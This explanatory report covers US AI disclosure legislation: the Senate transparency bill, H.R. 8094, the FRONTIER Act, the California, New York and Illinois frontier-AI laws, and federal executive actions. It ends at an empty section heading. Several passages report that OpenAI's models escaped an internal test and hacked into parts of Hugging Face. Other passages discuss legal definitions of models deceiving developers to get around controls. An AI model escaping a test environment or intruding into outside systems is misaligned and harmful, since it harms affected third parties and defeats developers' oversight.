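# Bipartisan US bills on AI developer disclosure, and why comprehensive federal AI legislation stalls

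## How does Congress pass a law, and what must AI developers already disclose?

AI developer disclosure laws require companies that build AI systems to tell the public or a government agency how those systems work, what dangers the companies have tested for, and how they guard the systems against theft and misuse. Since 2023, Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress have jointly proposed several such laws, but none had been enacted by early December 2026. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own, and President Donald Trump has obtained voluntary promises from the largest companies.

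Pressure on Congress grew sharply in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its newest models had reached the open internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. In August, Buchanan, a law firm that follows Congress for its clients, reported that many members were hurrying to write safeguards, and that Congress had passed only one AI bill since January 2025, against deepfakes and "revenge porn". Little had changed by December 4, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts in circulation, some bipartisan, and no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

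### From bill to law

A federal law begins as a bill, which any member of either chamber of Congress, the House of Representatives or the Senate, can introduce. Many sponsors first publish a discussion draft, which has no formal standing, to collect comments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did this with the broadest disclosure bill of 2026. In June they released a draft called the Great American AI Act, as Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC*. Colleagues in both parties criticized it, and by August, according to Buchanan, the two had reworked it into a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

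The chamber then sends the bill to the committee that handles its subject. For AI, that is usually the House Committee on Energy and Commerce or the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes the committee's options for H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on March 26, 2026. Energy and Commerce can hold hearings, call witnesses, and amend, approve or reject the bill. Members amend and vote on bills at a meeting called a markup. Most bills never reach a markup. The chair sets the agenda, and a bill the chair leaves off it generally goes no further.

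A bill that leaves committee needs a vote of the whole chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which bills come up for a vote, and bills pass by simple majority. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but ending debate there usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so in practice most bills need some support from the minority party. Both chambers must approve identical text. If their versions differ, one chamber accepts the other's version, or negotiators from both write a compromise and both chambers vote again.

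Finally, the president can sign the bill or veto it. If the president does neither within ten days, excluding Sundays, the bill becomes law provided Congress is still in session. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The veto matters for AI bills because Trump, as AP put it, has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. The 119th opened on January 3, 2025 and ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies, and a sponsor can only revive it by reintroducing the text under a new number and starting over in committee. In early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 8094 had about four weeks left. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will run the committees that receive any successor bills.

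### What the laws mean by disclosure

Zweifel-Keegan found the June federal draft remarkably similar in scope to the state laws, so one set of definitions largely works for both. The newest definitions come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315.

The law defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model that learned from a broad set of data and can take on many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including any later rounds, used more than 10^26 computing operations. That would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar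 year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties.

The disclosures these companies must make mostly concern catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring software and chatbots that give bad medical advice, however many people they affect.

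Four kinds of disclosure recur in the state laws and the federal bills.

The frontier AI framework is the developer's standing safety plan. In Illinois it must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The company must publish the framework, comply with it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The company, not the state, writes the safety rules, but the state can enforce them.

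A transparency report covers one model, and the developer must publish it no later than the model's release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company can meet the requirement by including this information in a model card or system card, which AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

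Developers report safety incidents to the government, and the public sees little of what they report. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's freedom of information law, but from 2029 it will get a yearly summary without names.

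The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An episode like the Hugging Face intrusion, which physically hurt nobody and caused well under $1 billion in damage, would qualify only if a model deceived its own developer to get around controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that such a break-in was not reportable.

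Under the Illinois Act, an outside auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's disclosure section, which includes following its own published framework. The auditor does not assess whether that framework is good. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on site or take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

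### The three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the country's first frontier AI safety law, on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, update it every year, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to ZwillGen (2025). The law also requires transparency reports, directs incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and gives new legal protections to employees who report dangers. It doesn't require audits, but California passed laws in the fall of 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

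New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and on March 27, 2026 she signed the final version, described in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the law closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the final version replaced the original bill's floor of $100 million in computing costs with California's two tiers of developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework and transparency-report duties identical.

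The differences are mostly in supervision. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and that office can write its own rules. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the state attorney general can also enforce parts of the law against large developers. None of this applies until January 1, 2027.

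In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law adds a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 1, 2027, to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement identifying the company, its offices, contacts and main owners, and pay a fee toward the cost of running the law. The framework and audit requirements take effect on January 1, 2028.

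The Illinois Act sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so on a plain reading the duty begins when the Act takes effect, at the start of 2027. Oddly, large developers would then have to summarize risk assessments carried out under a framework that the Act does not require them to write for another year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
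| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (final version) | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
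| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | In force | Signed, not yet in force | Signed, not yet in force |

So only one of the three laws, California's, bound anyone in early December 2026. It mattered most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. The penalties look small beside such companies' revenues. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so a person harmed by a violation could not sue under the Act.

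Congress could override all three laws, and members disagree about whether it should. The Illinois Act directs the state's emergency agency to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that matches or exceeds the Illinois rules and requires independent audits. A developer may then comply with the Illinois rules by following that federal standard. New York has a similar arrangement, but only for incident reporting. As of December 2026, no binding federal standard qualified for designation in Illinois.

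### The federal position

The federal government briefly had a mandatory reporting rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make developers report large training runs and safety test results to the government, and used the same 10^26 threshold to define which models it covered. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Congress had not passed a law that would have kept the requirement in place under a later president, and Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

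Trump set out his own approach on June 2, 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order mainly concerns hacking. Trump gave the agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The state laws instead use computing power and revenue as their test, regardless of what a model can do.

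The agencies were to design a voluntary framework for covered models with the companies. A developer that joins can ask the government whether its model is covered and give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. It can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

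*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis written for members of Congress, warned that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order left "covered frontier model" undefined and provided no new money.

Although the scheme is voluntary, the same analysis mentions that administration officials had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That intervention applied to one company and did not require any developer to disclose anything.

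Even where companies cooperate, the public learns little. The reviews' findings go to the government, which also kept the rules private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House that week to clear up confusion about the rules. Smaller developers that were not at the meeting could not read the framework they might later want to join.

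The second federal instrument is a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four steps:

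- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team to make sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and it does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On legislation, the signatories said only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

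Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation as ideas the accord shares with the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. But the accord lacks their disclosure requirements. Its auditors report to the company's board, and none of its four steps requires a company to publish a framework, describe a model's risks or tell any government about an incident.

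On December 3, officials met the signatories again and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, saying they "will aim" to have one meet by that January date to review their compliance. A new Congress will have been in session for four weeks by then.

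## What would the bills enforced by the Federal Trade Commission make developers disclose?

The White House accord lets companies keep their auditors' findings private. Two bipartisan bills from 2026, the AI Systems Transparency Act in the Senate and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) in the House, would require them to publish information about their models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues false advertising, fraud and broken privacy promises, would enforce both. Both bills also address everyday harms that the state laws leave out. For example, a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm does not pose a "catastrophic risk" under the Illinois Act, but the senators who wrote the Senate bill listed such chatbots as their first complaint.

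### Four senators, eight letters and a bill

In December 2025, Senators Katie Britt (R-Alabama), James Lankford (R-Oklahoma), Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) and Chris Coons (D-Delaware) wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika. They wanted better model cards and system cards, which they called "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025).

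They complained that cards could come out later than the products they described and followed no standard format. Companies did not always revise a card after learning something new about a model or changing its safeguards. They also objected that developers decided for themselves whether a release was major or minor, sometimes without explaining why.

In their letter to OpenAI, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published with *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, the senators cited reports of chatbots that had drafted suicide notes and given instructions on self-harm. Even chatbots aimed at children, with extra safeguards, had produced violent and sexual content. The senators reasoned that companies that struggle with fairly well-understood risks may be unable to manage more complex ones. So they also asked companies to keep the promises many had made, at the 2024 Seoul AI summit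 or in support of a G7 code of conduct, to be open about how they assess national security risks. They asked for answers by January 8, 2026.

A letter like this has no legal force, so a company can ignore it. On September 24, 2026, the same four senators put forward a bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the FTC would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements against "certain AI companies". Britt's office gave the bill the short name ASTA, according to Targeted News Service, which redistributes congressional press releases.

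The published summaries of ASTA are short. According to *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, from the Delaware radio station WGMD, companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, what safeguards protect children and adults, and what measures keep the systems from being misused or operating dangerously. They would also have to update these disclosures whenever they release a new model or substantially change an existing one.

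Most of these requirements address complaints in the letters. The safeguards requirement corresponds to the reports about children, the misuse requirement to worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the updating requirement to cards that companies did not keep up to date. The bill seems to be the senators' response to a voluntary system that had not satisfied them. But if it lets companies define "substantial" changes, developers will decide which changes count, much as they now decide which releases are major, and one of the senators' complaints could easily return.

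ASTA would apply to open-source models as well as closed ones. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers and can add a safeguard quickly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it privately. A disclosure about an open model therefore describes the model as the developer released it, and may be wrong about the copies people use. WGMD's summary does not cover whether someone who modifies an open model would also owe a disclosure.

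The summaries also don't specify how large a company must be for the bill to cover it, whether the disclosures go to the public or only to the FTC, when the duties begin, or what penalties apply. They don't mention any duty to have safeguards, so a company with weak protections for children might comply by describing them accurately. Any pressure to improve those protections would then have to come from parents, journalists and regulators who read the description.

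### Whom H.R. 8094 would cover

The House bill is older and much more detailed. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, introduced the first version, H.R. 6881, in December 2023 with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. It never left committee and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Beyer used it as a starting point for the new bill, and a March 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives still carries the drafting tag "118H6881", for the 118th Congress. He introduced the new version on March 26, 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 8094*, still listed that as the latest action in June.

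The text, which the government published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), covers anyone who "provides use of or services from" a foundation model that meets any one of four tests:

- the model performs very well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumer protection, civil rights or public health, among other things, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
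- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through another company's product;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its training, including later rounds, used more than 10^26 computing operations.

Only the last test resembles the one in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The first test is very broad. A model generally needs only a billion parameters (learned numbers) to qualify as a foundation model, and models of that size can run on a phone. There is no minimum revenue, whereas the heavier duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill also extends the FTC's reach to nonprofit organizations, which the agency normally cannot regulate, so a nonprofit laboratory would count.

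The four tests are based on the model, regardless of the size of the company offering it. Read literally, they would cover a three-person startup whose app runs on another company's chatbot model, because the startup provides services from a model with over 10 million users. The sponsors reduced the requirements for companies that build products on another covered model. Such a company would link to the original developer's disclosures, if those comply with the rules, and add its own only for significant changes or retraining.

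Small businesses and companies less than a year old would also get help. The FTC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, would write sample guidance and a template for them. Each company would get a single three-month grace period from penalties, starting the day it becomes covered. During that time, the FTC would send a technically qualified representative to meet with the company several times. After the grace period, a small firm would have to make the same disclosures as a large company such as Google.

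The largest exemption is for a "fully open-source model", which the bill does not define. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data or training code. If the FTC treated such models as fully open source, it would exempt most of the popular downloadable models, and the test based on 10 million downloads would cover few others. If the FTC also required developers to publish the data and code, the exemption would be narrow and reasonable, because a developer that has published everything has little left to disclose. ASTA's published outline has no such exemption, so a widely downloaded model could fall under the Senate bill but not the House one.

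### The eight disclosures

H.R. 8094 would not itself order companies to publish anything. It would order the FTC to write regulations that do, and those regulations would have to cover eight subjects:

1. the sources of the training data, how the company collects it, and whether the company also collects and keeps data from people using the model;
2. the rough size and composition of the training data, including its languages and demographic information;
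3. the company's procedures for governing data;
4. the model's intended purposes, foreseen limitations and risks, version, release date, past edits and knowledge cutoff, along with the company's procedures for monitoring and responding to incidents;
5. the languages the model supports;
6. the company's efforts to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a similar government-approved standard, or a model specification, meaning a document that describes how a model should behave;
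7. the model's results on public or industry-standard tests, and the precautions it takes with risky questions;
8. the computing power used to train and run the model.

The first three subjects concern data, which is a minor topic in the state frontier laws. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. Performers have an interest in knowing whether companies trained models on their work, but they might not find out from the disclosures. The bill calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of sources, and the FTC would have to decide whether developers must name individual websites and film libraries or can just write "publicly available video".

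The bill differs most from a law about catastrophe in its seventh subject, which names twelve areas where a model could give inaccurate or harmful answers. Some are familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Others are medical questions, elections, policing, education, public services, hiring, and decisions about loans and housing. Another is information about vulnerable people, including minors and the elderly. A company whose model answers questions in these areas would have to describe how the model handles them.

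On the most severe risks, however, H.R. 8094 requires less than California already does. A company would have to describe its efforts to follow a standard, but the wording allows that standard to be the company's own specification. It would not have to write and follow a safety framework, and it could run all the tests itself. It would have to describe its procedures for handling incidents, but not report any particular incident to the government. These duties apply to models that a company offers to others. The bill therefore would not have required OpenAI to tell the public about the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

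Each company would post the required information on its own website in a form that consumers can read. The FTC would run a central website with substantially similar information in machine-readable form, so that researchers could compare models in one place. Some material would go only to the FTC, such as personal data or details that would make a model easier to attack. A company that already publishes a system card could put the required information there, so the bill would partly standardize a document that the largest developers already write.

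Under H.R. 8094, companies could redact passages to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with another federal law, but they would have to mark and briefly justify each redaction. Unlike a similar list in California's SB 53, this one doesn't include trade secrets. A developer would therefore have a weaker basis for withholding details that a competitor might copy, such as the composition of its training data. Companies would probably fight over how much detail the FTC's rules should require, since they would have less to redact if the rules required less.

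The FTC would have one year from enactment to issue the regulations, which would take effect 90 days later. If the FTC took the full year, the first mandatory disclosures would appear about 15 months after the president signed the bill. The agency would then review the rules every year. Within the first year after enactment, it would also have to report to Congress on how it had implemented and enforced the rules, so the report could be due before they took effect.

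### How a missing disclosure becomes an "unfair or deceptive" practice

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can already use this ban against a company that lies in a system card. It has much less legal basis to act when a company publishes no card, because no general law requires one.

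H.R. 8094 would fill that gap by treating a violation of the disclosure rules as a violation of an FTC rule that defines an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC would need to show only that the rules required the information and the company failed to provide it, not that the omission misled or hurt anyone.

The shortcut also changes the penalties. For a first offense against the general ban, the FTC can usually do little more than order a company to stop. When a company breaks a specific rule and knew, or should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct, the government can ask a court for a civil penalty. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. A company that left out one required disclosure for a full year could face a penalty of up to about $19 million, though a judge would normally set a lower figure after weighing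 the company's culpability, record and ability to pay. Alston & Bird explained that these penalties come from the FTC's existing powers and that the bill creates no new ones.

For the largest developers, $19 million is still a small sum. Rules of this kind have led to much larger penalties when a breach affected many people. Congress used the same formula in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, and in 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $275 million for violating the resulting rule after collecting data from a great many children. But a paragraph missing from a system card is one omission, and a court might count it as one violation per day however many people use the model.

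The FTC would have to notify a company that the bill covers it, then wait at least 14 days before taking any action. FedScoop, in *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*, described this as two weeks' notice for violators, and it would probably work that way in practice, giving a company time to publish what it had left out. In most cases the FTC must also first offer a penalty case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to decide whether to take it.

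### Can the FTC write the rules?

Representative Sara Jacobs's office says in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) that people generally cannot find out what data a model learned from or how its developer trained and tested it. In a press release quoted by FedScoop, Beyer argued that disclosure would help users judge whether to trust a model for a given purpose, citing biased models that deny people housing or loans or contribute to faulty medical decisions. Lawler's reasons for the bill were trust, consumer protection and national security. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Beyer described the bill as a middle way between Europe's "heavy-touch" AI Act and the "Wild West", and mentioned many conversations with model developers.

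There is a good case for leaving the details to an agency. Tests and training methods change within months, so a list written into law in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. The FTC could revise its rules every year without a new act. Rules that Congress orders an agency to write also last longer than a president's order like Biden's, which Trump could rescind with a signature. To drop its rules, the FTC would have to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons in court, and the law would still require it to have rules on all eight subjects.

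The FTC normally has to follow a slow procedure, with extra notices and hearings, when it writes rules on unfair or deceptive practices. H.R. 8094 would let it use the ordinary procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final rule. The 1998 children's privacy law gave the FTC the same procedure and the same one-year deadline, and the agency finished just in time, in October 1999.

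AI disclosure is a harder subject than children's websites were, and the agency has changed since then. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review, and the next month he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. A White House that prefers voluntary agreements would therefore review the disclosure rules before the FTC issued them, although FedScoop described the plan as putting an "independent federal agency" in charge. The FTC could follow the letter of the bill and still require very little, for example by accepting one-line descriptions of training data. It could also raise the thresholds of 10 million users, 10 million downloads and 10^26 operations to whatever levels it "considers appropriate".

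The bill has no provision for a missed FTC deadline, and no company would have to disclose anything until the rules existed. The bill also gives the agency no extra money or staff, though the job requires expertise in machine learning.

Companies could also challenge the rules in court. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and "fully open-source" and "high levels of performance" are both unclear. The bill also contains a drafting error. It allows the FTC to change the number of "monthly output instances" in the first coverage test, but that test contains no such number. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier version. Congress could fix these problems in a markup, but the bill has not had one.

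Companies and safety groups each have a reason to want more than H.R. 8094 offers. Industry has asked for one federal standard in place of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government, but the bill has no preemption clause, so a developer would have to follow both the FTC's rules and California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill but wants rules that go beyond disclosure. In September 2026, it and other organizations argued in a letter to Senate leaders that companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). H.R. 8094 would make transparency compulsory but would not set such standards.

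### The two bills compared

| | AI Systems Transparency Act (Senate) | H.R. 8094 (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Britt and Lankford (Republicans), Coons and Schatz (Democrats) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Lawler (Republican) |
| Who is covered | "Certain AI companies"; summaries give no threshold | Anyone offering a foundation model that meets one of four tests: risky capabilities, 10 million monthly users, 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10^26 training operations |
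| Open-source models | Covered | Exempt if "fully open-source" |
| What they disclose | Data that models collect; safeguards for children and adults; measures against misuse and dangerous operation | Eight subjects, including training data, known risks, test results in twelve sensitive areas, and computing power |
| To whom | Not stated in summaries | The public, through company websites and a central FTC site; some material to the FTC only |
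| When | Start date not stated in summaries; updates with each new model or substantial change | 90 days after the FTC issues its rules, which are due one year after enactment |
| Enforcement | FTC; penalties not stated in summaries | FTC, with existing civil penalties for breaking a rule |
| Help for small firms | Not stated in summaries | Template, FTC adviser and a three-month grace period |

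## What would the FRONTIER Act require of the largest developers?

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require large developers to write a safety plan, follow it, and tell the government when a model escapes from a test, none of which H.R. 8094 would require. The very largest would also have to hire an outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The bill covers only catastrophic risk.

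Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 with two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Some later summaries, such as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), date the introduction to June, but in June the sponsors had released only the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which they took the bill.

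### From 269 pages to 74

The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had 269 pages, and rules for frontier models took up only part of the first of its four titles. The other titles dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes items as remote from AI safety as a review of liquid cooling for data centers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry, civil society and labor groups among the draft's opponents.

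The sponsors then moved most of the package into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The 74-page *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the frontier-model rules but changes most of the important numbers.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 4 | FRONTIER Act, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | Has trained a frontier model and had over $50 million in revenue last year | Has trained a frontier model |
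| Who must publish a framework | Developers with over $500 million in revenue last year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Outside checks | Licensed IVO every six months for all of those developers | Yearly compliance audit for all of them; licensed IVO as well for the very largest |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
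| Official in charge | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money authorized | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Power to suspend a model | No | Yes |
| Expiry of the disclosure and audit rules | Three years after enactment | None |

Developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks, so the draft's rules would have bound them for only two years before expiring. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the disclosure and audit sections would both end then. The FRONTIER Act's duties would last until Congress repealed them.

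Two of the cuts weaken the bill. The draft would have given employees fired for reporting a violation the right to get their jobs back, with double back pay. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee for doing so.

The loss of the draft's funding may matter as much. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft budgeted $300 million over three years for CAISI, the government's AI testing center. The Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, then license the IVOs and review every incident report developers submit. The only income the bill provides is a registration fee, which may cover only the cost of registration.

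### Three tiers, and four invented firms

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months.
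- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period.

Revenue from any business counts, including advertising, but only AI work counts as spending. A company includes its affiliates' figures and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. It cannot shrink the spending total through accounting choices, such as treating a training run as a long-term asset. But the definition of "affiliate" is badly drafted. Read literally, it covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a lab could argue that its direct parent company does not count.

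Suppose four firms have each trained a frontier model. The last column assumes that each earned the same revenue every year.

| Firm | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Position under the June draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $20 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer only | Not covered |
| Birch | $300 million | $2 billion | Large | Transparency and incident reports only |
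| Cedar | $6 billion | $8 billion | Large | Framework, and an IVO every six months |
| Dogwood | $90 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Framework, and an IVO every six months |

Cedar passes the $5 billion revenue test but misses the spending test by $2 billion, so it counts as large but not very large. It would have to publish a framework and pay an auditor to check its compliance, but no outsider would have to judge whether the framework is any good. Under the draft, an IVO would have done that twice a year. The change spares companies like Cedar much work, although a firm that spends $8 billion on AI may well build models as dangerous as Dogwood's.

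Alder spends more than Cedar but still falls into the lowest tier because it sells almost nothing. Daniel King, who supports the bill and works on AI at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls this a loophole. He would classify a company as "very large" if it met either the revenue test or the AI spending test. That would include both Alder and Cedar, but also a supermarket chain with $6 billion in sales that trained one frontier model on a modest budget. Counting only AI spending would exclude the supermarket chain, but Cedar would again be left out.

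Excluding some firms is part of the sponsors' aim. Franklin said in the July announcement that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for every frontier developer, whereas the bill would not require one for Alder. The institute's Nat Purser told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

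The bill's obligations depend on computing power and money, although Saxena described them as depending on what a system can do. This is a weakness if training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train today and a better method halves that, the next developer could build an equally dangerous one with 0.75 × 10^26 operations and have no obligations under the bill. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. King would allow changes in both directions, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on tests the Commerce Department chooses.

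The computing test may also cover too many companies, because the total includes any later retraining. A small company that downloads a frontier model and retrains it slightly might count as having "trained" a frontier model. The definition of a developer suggests that the company must have used enough computing itself to meet the test, but the wording is loose enough that a cautious startup would want a lawyer's opinion.

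### The framework and the reports

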